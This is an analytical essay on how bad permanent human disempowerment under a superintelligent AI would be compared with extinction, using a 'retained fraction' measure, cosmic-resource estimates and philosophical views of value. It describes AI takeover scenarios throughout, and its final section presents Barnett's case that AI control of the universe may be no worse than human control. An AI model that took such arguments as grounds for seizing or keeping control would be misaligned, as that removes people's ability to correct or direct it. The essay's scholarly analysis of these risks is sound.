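# How bad human survival under AI custody would be compared with extinction

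## What does it mean to survive under AI custody?

AI custody is a lasting state in which people survive but an artificial intelligence controls the future and they cannot take control back. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on this prospect. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

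The worry in the article is that computers people have put in charge of an economy or of nuclear defences could come to rank efficiency above their ethical obligations, not that they would hate people. Minsky told Darrach that unplugging such a machine would be no remedy, because for a country that depended on it, this would be like cutting off the food supply. In the same article, Minsky forecast a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which was wrong by decades. The remark about pets has held up better, but it leaves open how bad such a life would be compared with no human life at all, or with a future that people direct themselves.

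### Losing control for good

The AI in such a future would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI or a civilisation of AIs far more capable than humans at nearly every task. The usual term for what custody does to people is permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines this by two conditions: humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-run direction, and it has no realistic way to regain that influence. Both conditions can hold while people are numerous, healthy and rich.

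Custody differs from delegation in that people cannot reverse it. A government that lets AI systems run its power grid, its courts and most of its economy has not entered custody so long as it can still change the systems' objectives or replace them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component. Legal authority is little evidence of such influence, because a parliament might go on passing laws for centuries while none of them could change what the AIs did.

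People who have lost control to AI may find it very hard to tell whether the loss is permanent, because failing to regain control by some date does not prove that nobody ever will. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises the same difficulty about a totalitarian takeover in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), pointing out that an observer speaking soon afterwards might naturally call it permanent and be wrong. Strictly, then, custody covers only the cases where humans in fact have no way to regain control, whatever people believe at the time.

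Control by an AI could outlast any empire. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, discuss lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Human rulers die and their heirs want different things, but digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an original version to check that their goals have not drifted. These abilities could fix a system of government in place, whether AI systems set up a self-perpetuating order of their own or humans use AI to enforce one that humans designed.

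People live under AI custody only if the AIs themselves are in charge. Under a dictator with an AI police force, most people would be just as powerless, and their daily lives might look much the same, but a human would still be choosing what the future is for. MacAskill and Assadi observe that a stable dictatorship could turn out anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Two futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, show the difference between human rule and custody. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research, which is human rule, however oppressive. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and technological progress halts for ever. People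 in that world settle nearly all their own affairs, but they still live in custody because they can neither make nor undo the one decision that limits how far they can ever go.

Custody is usually easy to distinguish from extinction because people remain alive, but a reply to the forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a scenario that blurs the boundary. In it, a superintelligence unwilling to spare room for people now keeps only genetic data and Internet archives, then restarts humanity later, when people are no longer in the way. Everyone alive today would die, but the species and some of its culture would resume under custody. Whether this counts as survival depends on whether one cares about the people alive now or about humanity existing in the future.

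### A reserve, a managed society and a study population

"Custody" covers very different kinds of life, and an argument that is persuasive about one may not work at all for another. Three invented cases help to distinguish them.

In the reserve, the AI leaves people the Earth, or some large part of it, and takes everything else. People farm, vote, quarrel and fall ill much as they do now, and they govern themselves in local matters. The AI hardly ever communicates with them and steps in only to stop them from settling space or building a rival. It neither harms nor helps them, so if a plague comes, their own doctors have to deal with it.

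The managed society is the comfortable case. The AI runs the economy, medicine and law, and people live long, safe and prosperous lives under rules that they did not write and cannot repeal. It most resembles the "Benevolent Dictator" scenario on Tegmark's list, in which, by Conn's summary, everybody knows that the AI is in charge and most people think this is a good thing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* sketches a similar future, in which people have relatively few resources but superintelligence makes those resources go a long way. Their growth would still be limited, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. Nobody with a small allotment could ever develop to the level of the AIs in charge, however long they lived.

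In the study population, the AI keeps a few thousand people to study them. Their conditions depend on what it is studying. An AI interested in how people behave when left alone would give them a good habitat, but one interested in how they respond to injury would not. Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario is of this kind, and its inhabitants feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. It is clearer to assume that the population dwindled over generations through low birth rates, because if the AI had killed eight billion people, the killing would dominate any judgement about the survivors' lives.

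In each of these cases, the AI could have various feelings about people, or none. It might run a managed society because it is devoted to human good (AI stewardship, a special case of custody) or because contented people are less trouble. It might maintain the reserve out of respect or indifference.

### An existential catastrophe in which nobody dies

Much of the writing on this subject treats custody as an existential catastrophe, a term that has always covered more than human extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the idea of existential risk, defines such a risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a good future. An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens.

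In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature approach the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismally bad and cannot be fixed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later destroys them permanently.

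Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes an AI that humans built, so the fate of the people on the reserve doesn't settle how custody should be classified. Those people stagnate, but the AI's civilisation would presumably reach technological maturity. If it then filled the reachable universe with things of no value, the whole outcome would be a flawed realisation, with some people living in a small part of it. Custody under a "Gatekeeper" that froze technology everywhere would be stagnation. If people had governed themselves well for ten thousand years after maturity before losing control, the outcome would be subsequent ruination.

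Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies the possibilities by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" where civilisation stands but in a terrible form with little or no value. If custody belongs in any of these groups, it belongs in the last, because humanity would lose everything it could otherwise have become. However, "dystopia" is an odd word for the managed society, where most people might report being happy. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that the definition is not meant to exclude the value of other animals, successors to *Homo sapiens*, or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos.

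MacAskill and Assadi say that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. They imagine a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. By the standards of conservation, pandas are doing all right. They have protected habitat and people who want them to live, but no say in what happens to the planet, or even to their own forests. The human case is worse because custody would deprive people of a civilisation, which pandas were never going to build.

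In their panda example, MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that the future has near-zero value rather than deriving this from people's loss of control. The example therefore shows that custody can be an existential catastrophe, but not that it must be. It might not be one if the AI kept people on a reserve and populated the galaxies with flourishing minds. Greaves goes further and allows that even human extinction caused by a non-sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe, if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare.

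### The retained fraction

A yes-or-no label is in any case a blunt instrument for comparing a plague-ridden reserve with a comfortable managed society. A number does better. Let *V* stand for the value of an outcome, and let the human-directed future be the one in which people keep control and make good use of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The retained fraction of a given form of custody is then

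$$r = \frac{V(\text{custody}) - V(\text{extinction})}{V(\text{human-directed future}) - V(\text{extinction})}$$

On this scale, extinction is 0, the human-directed future is 1, and custody is *r*. "Nearly as bad as extinction" means that *r* is close to 0, "far better than extinction" means that it is close to 1, and "worse than extinction" means that it is negative.

Extinction is a convenient benchmark because using it doesn't require deciding where zero value lies. Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and notes that a quantity defined as a difference requires no privileged zero point. Neither does *r*, which is a ratio of two such differences. If extinction scores 0, custody 10 and the human-directed future 1,000, then *r* is 0.01. Adding 500 to every score leaves both differences unchanged,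 and doubling every score doubles both, so *r* stays at 0.01 in either case.

We can also read *r* as a bet. A gamble with probability *p* of the human-directed future, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of *p* on this scale. Someone who ranks gambles by expected value should therefore be indifferent between the gamble and certain custody when *p* equals *r*. If the managed society has an *r* of 0.01, that person should give it up for any chance of the human-directed future above 1%, even if that leaves a nearly 99% chance that everyone dies. Many people who would agree that custody is "nearly as bad as extinction" might hesitate to make that trade.

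Even if *r* is tiny, lives under custody need not be miserable, and their total value could still be large. The human-directed future is an extremely high standard, and a millionth of its value might still exceed that of everything good that has happened so far. *r* also doesn't compare custody with what people would actually do if they kept control, since they might waste the opportunity or destroy themselves.

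Definitions of existential catastrophe differ in how low *r* must be for custody to count. One that Greaves considers counts any event at least nearly as bad as premature extinction, which would include custody only if *r* is near or below 0. Another in the same paper counts any event that loses a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Custody with an *r* of 0.3 plausibly meets that definition because it loses 70% of the value at stake, though it is far less bad than extinction.

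The result then depends on *V*, meaning whose good counts and how, so people who agree on every fact about how people live in the managed society could still disagree about *r*. Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Someone who cares only about the well-being of people alive today might score extinction at 0, custody at 90 and the human-directed future at 100, for an *r* of 0.9. Someone who counts all future lives, thinks value grows in proportion to the resources used well, and assumes people get a millionth of those resources will get an *r* of about 0.000001, if what the AI does with the rest is neither good nor bad. A third person may give even comfortable lives a low score because they think a life without political freedom has lost most of what makes it worth having.

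The formula fails for people who think the human-directed future is no better than extinction, because the bottom of the fraction is then zero or negative and *r* loses its intended meaning. They can still say whether custody is better or worse than extinction, but cannot use this scale to say by how much. Greaves notes that people disagree about whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all, since some views give suffering much more weight than happiness, and some people think humanity's effects on other species make its early disappearance a net good.

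Forecasters often don't state their choice of *V*, so the same outcome can get opposite names. One forecaster may count the managed society as "humanity is fine" because everybody lives, while another counts it as "humanity is doomed" because nobody will ever get control back. Their published chances of doom could then be far apart although they expect exactly the same events. Similarly, Minsky thought people would be lucky to end up as pets, presumably because he was comparing that with death. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers the same remark in terms of freedom and calls the future it describes dystopian, "regardless of whether AI is friendly or not".

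## How much attainable value would a confined humanity keep?

A humanity confined to the Solar System would have about one star for every 400 billion billion that a free one could reach, so its share of the available resources would be tiny by any estimate. Its share of the attainable value is much less certain, because philosophers disagree about whether a civilisation with a billion times the resources could be anywhere near a billion times as good.

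### The size of the cosmic endowment

The usual estimate of what people could reach comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. In their scheme, machines take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm powers launchers that fire small self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within range. If each probe carries a 30-gram payload, the launches use no more than about six hours of the Sun's output. Because space is expanding, a probe can never catch galaxies beyond a certain distance, which depends on its speed. Probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and about 4.1 billion at 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg checked their designs against known physics rather than current engineering ability.

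The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. Taking a rounder 10¹¹ stars per galaxy and the highest of the three speeds, the endowment and one solar system's share of it are

$$4\times10^{9}\times10^{11}=4\times10^{20}\ \text{stars},\qquad \frac{1}{4\times10^{20}}=2.5\times10^{-21}$$

People on a reserve that covers only the Earth would have much less. The Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ of the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun gives off, or roughly one part in two billion. If other stars are about as bright as the Sun, the Earth's sunlight is around 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the endowment.

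Toby Ord (2021) reaches similar fractions by a different method in *The Edges of Our Universe*. He counts everything that light leaving the Earth today could ever reach, and uses a newer and higher estimate of how densely galaxies fill space. This gives 20 billion galaxies, between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and a total power of 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, of which the Earth's sunlight is 5 × 10⁻³⁰. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, which most cosmologists accept but could be wrong. Alien civilisations might also have claimed some of the galaxies first. But the fractions would stay tiny even after very large corrections. If people could have had only one in a million of the galaxies, one solar system would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, and if they could never have left the Milky Way, it would be 4 × 10⁻¹².

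Stars matter here because of the lives they could support. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, so at ten billion people per star it could hold 10²³ people at once. If minds could run on computers, it could hold far more. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸.

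The fraction a confined humanity would keep depends heavily on the unit, though it is minuscule in every case. Bostrom assigns ten billion people to each star, so a reserve of ten billion people on Earth keeps 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the endowment by headcount, even though it gets only 10⁻³⁰ of the light. If there could instead have been 10²⁵ computer-based minds around every star, the same ten billion people are 2.5 × 10⁻³⁶ of the possible population, a fraction smaller by a factor of a million billion.

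People in custody lose nearly all of their endowment because the AI never hands it back, and almost none of the loss comes from delay. Ord calculates that the reachable region shrinks by one part in five billion each year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies and waiting ten million would lose about 0.2%. If an AI ruled for ten million years, left the galaxies untouched and then handed everything back, people would still have almost their whole endowment.

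### How long a confined humanity could last

The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, though the Sun itself has about five billion years left. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and Ord notes that new stars will keep forming for between one trillion and 100 trillion years. If settled stars could support people for five trillion years on average, that would be a thousand times as long as the Sun has left. The confined population's share of all the years people could live would then be about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, a thousand times smaller than its share of the stars.

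The same correction does not apply to energy. Small stars last so long because they burn their fuel slowly, so a longer life does not mean a proportionally larger supply. But if minds run on computers, waiting could let them do more with the same energy, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, the background temperature in 500 billion years will be about a trillionth of today's 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so a given store of energy could then support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether hardware could work in such cold. A free civilisation could at least try to save its energy for that era, while people living on daily sunlight have to use it as it arrives.

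An AI could move the humans in its custody to another star before the Sun died, or supply them from its own stores, and either would take very little of its resources. A fixed allotment would still eventually run out. Vladimir Nesov points out in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that long after the last stars have gone out, a small allotment would force its inhabitants to shrink their civilisation or end it.

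### From resources to value

To turn a share of resources into a retained fraction, someone has to decide how value grows with the amount of good in the world. Let one unit be the well-being in a single flourishing solar system, and suppose that the human-directed future fills all 4 × 10²⁰ systems equally well. Differences in duration and anything of value that the AI itself creates are left out for now. Extinction then has a value of zero, and if *f* is the function that converts total well-being into value,

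$$r=\frac{f(1)}{f(4\times10^{20})}$$

The simplest choice is a linear function, where twice as much well-being is always twice as good, as classical utilitarians believe. In that case, *r* equals the share of the stars.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, describes a bounded alternative that adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. Their example is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out just below 1. If it bends at about the scale of one solar system, a single flourishing system has 76% of the greatest possible value, and the other 400 billion billion can add only the remaining 24%.

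A logarithmic function lies between these two. It has no ceiling, but each doubling of a large total adds only about as much value as the previous one.

| How value grows | Value of one solar system | Value of the human-directed future | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *f*(*x*) = *x* | 1 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Logarithmic: *f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) | 0.69 | 47.4 | 0.015 |
| Bounded: *f*(*x*) = tanh *x* | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

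Every row uses the same inputs, so the difference between "almost everything lost" and "most of it kept" comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Where the curve bends matters as much as whether it has a ceiling. If tanh bends at the scale of a galaxy instead of a solar system, *r* falls from 0.76 to about 10⁻¹¹. Someone who thinks custody keeps most of what matters therefore needs a ceiling low enough for a single solar system to nearly reach.

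The shape of the curve also determines how much living conditions in custody matter. Suppose the managed society has a full unit of well-being and the reserve, with fewer people and harder lives, has a twentieth of that. On the bounded function, *r* is 0.76 for the managed society and 0.05 for the reserve. On the linear function, the managed society keeps twenty times as much value as the reserve, but both lose more than 99.999999999999999999% of the attainable value.

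### A gamble against common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future they call common-sense utopia to test whether value has a low ceiling. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

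MacAskill and Assadi consider trading common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term and a 0.1% chance of something even better. They report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no possible future is good enough to justify the trade. Anyone who refuses it because of how good the outcomes are must place common-sense utopia above 0.001 on a scale from extinction (0) to the best future (1). If value is linear in resources and common-sense utopia takes up about one solar system, it scores only 2.5 × 10⁻²¹, which makes the gamble better by a factor of 400 million billion.

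However, people might refuse for reasons other than a belief that value has a ceiling. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use the same utopia and point out that a person could consider a gamble the better prospect and still think it wrong to choose, for instance because it takes huge risks with other people's lives. The numbers are also hard to grasp, since nobody has any feel for what 400 billion billion happy solar systems would be like.

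Common-sense utopia differs from custody because its inhabitants run their own affairs and go on making discoveries. The best society under custody might match it in health, wealth and pleasure. Someone who gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.8 should therefore score that society at 0.8 minus whatever they think freedom and the growth of human knowledge are worth.

### The trouble with a low ceiling

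Under a bounded function, the value of adding more good depends on how much already exists. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the welfare of ancient societies and distant aliens would then affect what people ought to do today, which seems absurd. They add that a ceiling may make little difference in practice. If the universe is full of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Value would then be linear over the range that people can affect, and *r* would again be 2.5 × 10⁻²¹.

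This last step works only if the curve flattens over a range much larger than anything humanity could add. The tanh function that bends at one solar system doesn't meet this condition. Under that function, a confined humanity still adds about 86% of the value a free one could, however much well-being exists elsewhere. But in a well-populated universe, the total is already so close to the ceiling that even a free humanity could add almost nothing, so human extinction would hardly matter. A defender of low ceilings who wants survival to matter must therefore apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes and ignore everyone else.

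Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with that version too. It can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. It must also account for suffering. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a civilisation of millions of galaxies in which happiness and misery exactly cancel out would be no better than extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia would make it nearly as good as possible. If it instead limits the good and the bad separately, a very small amount of misery can lower the score enormously. With the tanh function, a civilisation that fills every star system with happiness except for one full of equally intense misery scores 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, while a small managed society with no misery would score 0.76. It seems very odd to prefer the small society so strongly because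 of one star system in 400 billion billion.

Badness may have no limit even if goodness does. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, even a chance of about one in 10²² that the whole reachable universe becomes such a hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The view that rates comfortable custody most highly could then imply that extinction is better than any gamble on the future.

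These are serious objections, but the linear view recommends giving up a wonderful world for a minute chance of a larger one, which many people will find just as hard to accept. A person who is unsure might average the two views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in one unbounded view and two bounded ones, which differ only in how bad the worst futures are on each. They put common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others, for an average of 0.53. Replacing those figures with 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ and 0.76 gives an average of 0.51.

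Such an average assumes that all three views place the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice arbitrary and give a historical reason to doubt it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone averaging this way would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions, merely because there turned out to be more galaxies. The methods they consider more plausible give the unbounded view higher stakes. If its stakes are a million times higher than those of the bounded views, the average drops from 0.51 to about 0.0000015. People who reach an *r* of around one half by splitting their confidence evenly should therefore not put much trust in it.

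### Why most good futures might fall far short

The main argument of *No Easy Eutopia* is about free societies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the attainable value, and "easygoing" if many would. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, so even a future that seems wonderful to everyone living in it probably falls far short of the best.

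One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, not their sum. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives would be worth only 0.034. A civilisation could be rich, free and at peace but own billions of digital minds as property, or pursue the wrong idea of what makes a life go well, and its inhabitants might never notice the mistake. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources used well, achieving most of the possible value would also require settling most of the reachable galaxies and devoting them to something close to the best possible use. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of that value.

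On a linear view, such a high standard hardly makes custody look better by comparison. Suppose people kept control and settled everything, but used it a thousand times less efficiently than they could have. They would get 0.001 of the attainable value, which is still 400 million billion times as much as one perfectly run solar system would produce.

If people kept control and chose to stay at home, they would have the same share of the stars as a confined population, and a linear function would give them the same very low score. So the astronomical part of the loss comes from never using the galaxies, which can happen with or without an AI in charge. Someone who thinks a free humanity would lose almost nothing by never leaving the Solar System needs a reason other than the lost galaxies, such as the loss of freedom, to call custody terrible.

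### Maxipok and the two clusters

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no weight to how good the future is beyond that point. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this makes sense only if futures fall into two tight clusters of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing anyone does can put the future between them. They call this assumption Dichotomy.

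They separate the two ways an action can help. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for doing nothing in particular. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the gain in expected value is

$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

Under Maxipok, only the first term matters. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later year 5% less valuable. The first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05, so the government would do more harm than good, but Maxipok implies we should choose it anyway.

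Whether custody falls in the high or low cluster under Dichotomy depends on why one believes there are two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi examine three possible reasons. If value has a low ceiling, nearly any decent surviving civilisation ends up close to it, so a comfortable managed society is in the high cluster. If the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, people on a small allotment are in the low cluster, whatever they do with it. If reasonably good civilisations tend to improve until they are nearly ideal, custody could still leave people near zero, because they cannot redirect most of the endowment however wise they become. Two people who both accept Dichotomy, and with it Maxipok, could therefore disagree about whether to work towards comfortable custody as an "OK outcome" or to prevent it as a catastrophe.

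MacAskill and Assadi find none of the three reasons convincing and offer two general arguments against Dichotomy. One is that uncertainty over many possible distributions of value tends to blur any sharp clusters. The other is that different groups may divide the galaxies between them, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between zero and the best possible.

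Division matters a great deal for custody because an AI could leave people more than one solar system. On the linear view, leaving them a galaxy would raise *r* to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and leaving them 1% of everything would raise it to 0.01. Raising their share from one solar system to 1% would then be worth as much as turning one percentage point of extinction risk into the human-directed future. Under maxipok, this gain doesn't count, because a future that loses 99% of its potential is still a catastrophe. If outcomes don't fall into the two clusters, custody covers a range of outcomes, and on the linear view the better ones differ from the worse mainly in how much people are given.

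### Why comfort would be cheap

Nesov argues that a small allotment is also the only material hardship that an AI would have much reason to impose. People usually treat others badly when treating them well takes a lot of resources or when mistreating them is useful. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat, and conquerors have exploited conquered people for their labour. A technologically mature superintelligence would get nothing useful from people, so it would have no such motive. It also wouldn't be short of medicine, housing or skill. Nesov thinks its only real constraints in the long run would be matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Once it had set aside some matter for people, it would need only a fraction of that allotment to turn the matter into an excellent place to live.

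An AI with even slight goodwill could cure disease, end poverty and extend lives while giving up almost nothing it wanted for its other aims. Giving people a larger part of the universe would require a greater sacrifice, because the AI would lose whatever they gained. If the whole endowment were scaled to the world's present wealth of roughly $400 trillion, the Solar System's share would be about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Because that share is so small, generosity would be easy for the AI, but on the linear view it would also be worth very little compared with what people had lost.

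The argument shows only that an AI would save very little by making people miserable, not that it would make them comfortable. In the discussion below Nesov's post, one commenter objects that a billionaire could easily spare a couple of dollars for any given stranger, yet most strangers never get them, and that people would have no say in what form their survival took. The AI running the reserve could cure a plague with almost no resources and still not do it, because it has no interest in doing so. It could also have a reason to withhold power, since giving people real power to overrule it would put everything it controls at risk, however few stars they asked for.

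It is also unclear how much the lost resources would matter to an individual. Bostrom observes that extra wealth does less and less for people today once they have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he suggests that advanced technology could change this by turning matter into longer lives and greater mental powers, perhaps without sharply diminishing returns. Divided equally among the eight billion people alive now, the endowment would give each of them 50 billion stars. If a person could use that share to live for billions of years with a vastly expanded mind, even the most comfortable custody would deprive each living person of an astronomical amount of value, besides the loss of the people who would never be born. Living people would lose very little, however, if a few centuries of good health are about as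 much as anyone can enjoy.

### A tiny fraction of an enormous good

A world that retained only 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of attainable value could still be very good. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse points out that today's world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, so a "near-zero" future could still contain far more good than people have enjoyed so far.

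The numbers support him. If a managed society of a hundred billion people lasted as long as the Sun and each person lived a hundred years, it would contain 5 × 10¹⁸ lives, tens of millions of times as many as have been lived so far. If those lives were good, someone who adds up well-being linearly should consider this one of the best things that could happen compared with extinction, but still a nearly total loss compared with the human-directed future.

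If extinction and custody were the only possible outcomes, it would be enough to know that *r* was positive. The size of *r* matters when people could trade one risk for another. Suppose a plan would turn a 10% chance of extinction into a 10% chance of comfortable custody, but would also reduce the chance of the human-directed future. With a linear function, the benefit is a tenth of 2.5 × 10⁻²¹, so reducing the chance of the human-directed future by even one part in a billion billion would far outweigh it. With the tanh function, the plan would be worth a reduction of up to 7.6 percentage points.

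## Does it matter what the AI does with everything else?

The estimates so far leave out any good or harm that the AI itself creates. It would hold almost all of the cosmic endowment, so what it does with it could easily outweigh everything that happens to people. People living in a reserve might not be able to tell whether the galaxies around them were full of flourishing artificial minds or paperclips, but the universe would be far better in the first case.

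Let *h* be the value of the human remnant, *a* the value of what the AI makes of the rest, and *H* the value of the human-directed future. Zero stands for a reachable universe in which nothing good or bad happens. Suppose also that the AI pursues the same projects whether or not it spares people, which is a fair approximation if all it gives them is one solar system. Custody is then worth *h* + *a*, extinction at the hands of the same AI is worth *a*, and the retained fraction is

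$$r=\frac{(h+a)-a}{H-a}=\frac{h}{H-a}$$

Some made-up numbers, with *H* at 100 and *h* at 1, show how this works.

| What the AI makes of the rest | *a* | Extinction by the AI | Custody | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering | −100 | −100 | −99 | 0.005 |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Half the value people could have created | 50 | 50 | 51 | 0.02 |
| Nearly all of it | 98 | 98 | 99 | 0.5 |

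A valuable AI civilisation makes both outcomes less bad and a cruel one makes both worse, but sparing people adds exactly 1 in every row. The retained fraction still changes, because *a* changes how much there is to lose. In the last row, the universe is just one point short of the best it could have been, even though people keep only half of what was at stake.

Adding *h* to *a* like this fits the linear view. If value has a low ceiling, a good AI civilisation would make human survival nearly worthless, for the same reason that a universe full of other civilisations would. Under the tanh function that bends at one solar system, if the AI had already produced as much well-being as three flourishing solar systems, adding a human one would raise total value only from 0.995 to 0.999.

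### Would a misaligned AI's universe be worthless?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out an argument for AI catastrophe in six premises. The first five concern whether AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone optimistic about *a* could accept the first five and reject the sixth.

Carlsmith considers a few grounds for such optimism. He rejects the argument that all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right goals because those goals are right. A program built to lose at chess will not, as it gets smarter, start to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to relieve poverty, even once it knows what people mean by "good". He finds it harder to assess whether such minds would converge on cooperation for strategic reasons, but points out that intelligent, strategic humans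 have committed plenty of atrocities, and that AIs much more powerful than people would have little to gain by being nice to them. He also mentions, without trying to settle it, the possibility that the AIs that took over might happen to be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want or share some human values. Much of the disagreement about *a* depends on this last possibility.

In the pessimistic picture, an AI pursues a pointless goal and converts the galaxies into paperclips, to use the stock example. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people resist this picture because they imagine AIs as humanity's children. In a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Christiano suggests that corporations are just as good a comparison, and that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe doing its own strange version of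 maximising profit.

But an AI's universe could be "close to worthless" compared with what people would have created and still matter far more than the human reserve. Suppose that value is linear, that people keep one solar system, and that a billionth of the AI's resources supports lives as good as those people would have created. Then *a* would be only a billionth of *H* but 400 billion times as large as *h*, so almost all the good that existed would be in the AI's part of the universe. Suffering there could also matter more than the reserve. Animals evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel it for the same reason. If a billionth of the endowment were used for miserable workers, their suffering would outweigh the happiness of any number of people on one reserve.

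### Barnett's case for the AIs

Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks the AIs' lives could be worth a great deal more than a billionth. A civilisation of paperclip maximisers could be conscious and take satisfaction in every paperclip, and he doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch deserves more moral weight than an AI's desire for paperclips. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans are both plausibly conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. And AIs that learn largely from human writing would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if their preferences differed somewhat from people's.

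The other half of Barnett's case is that humans are not very good at this either. Few people are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible to exist. Most would rather preserve wild nature than build data centres on it to house happy minds, and most of the conscious animals people breed are raised for food. Barnett expects that people with obedient AI would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. So he sees no clear reason, from a total utilitarian standpoint, to expect a better universe from human control than from AI control.

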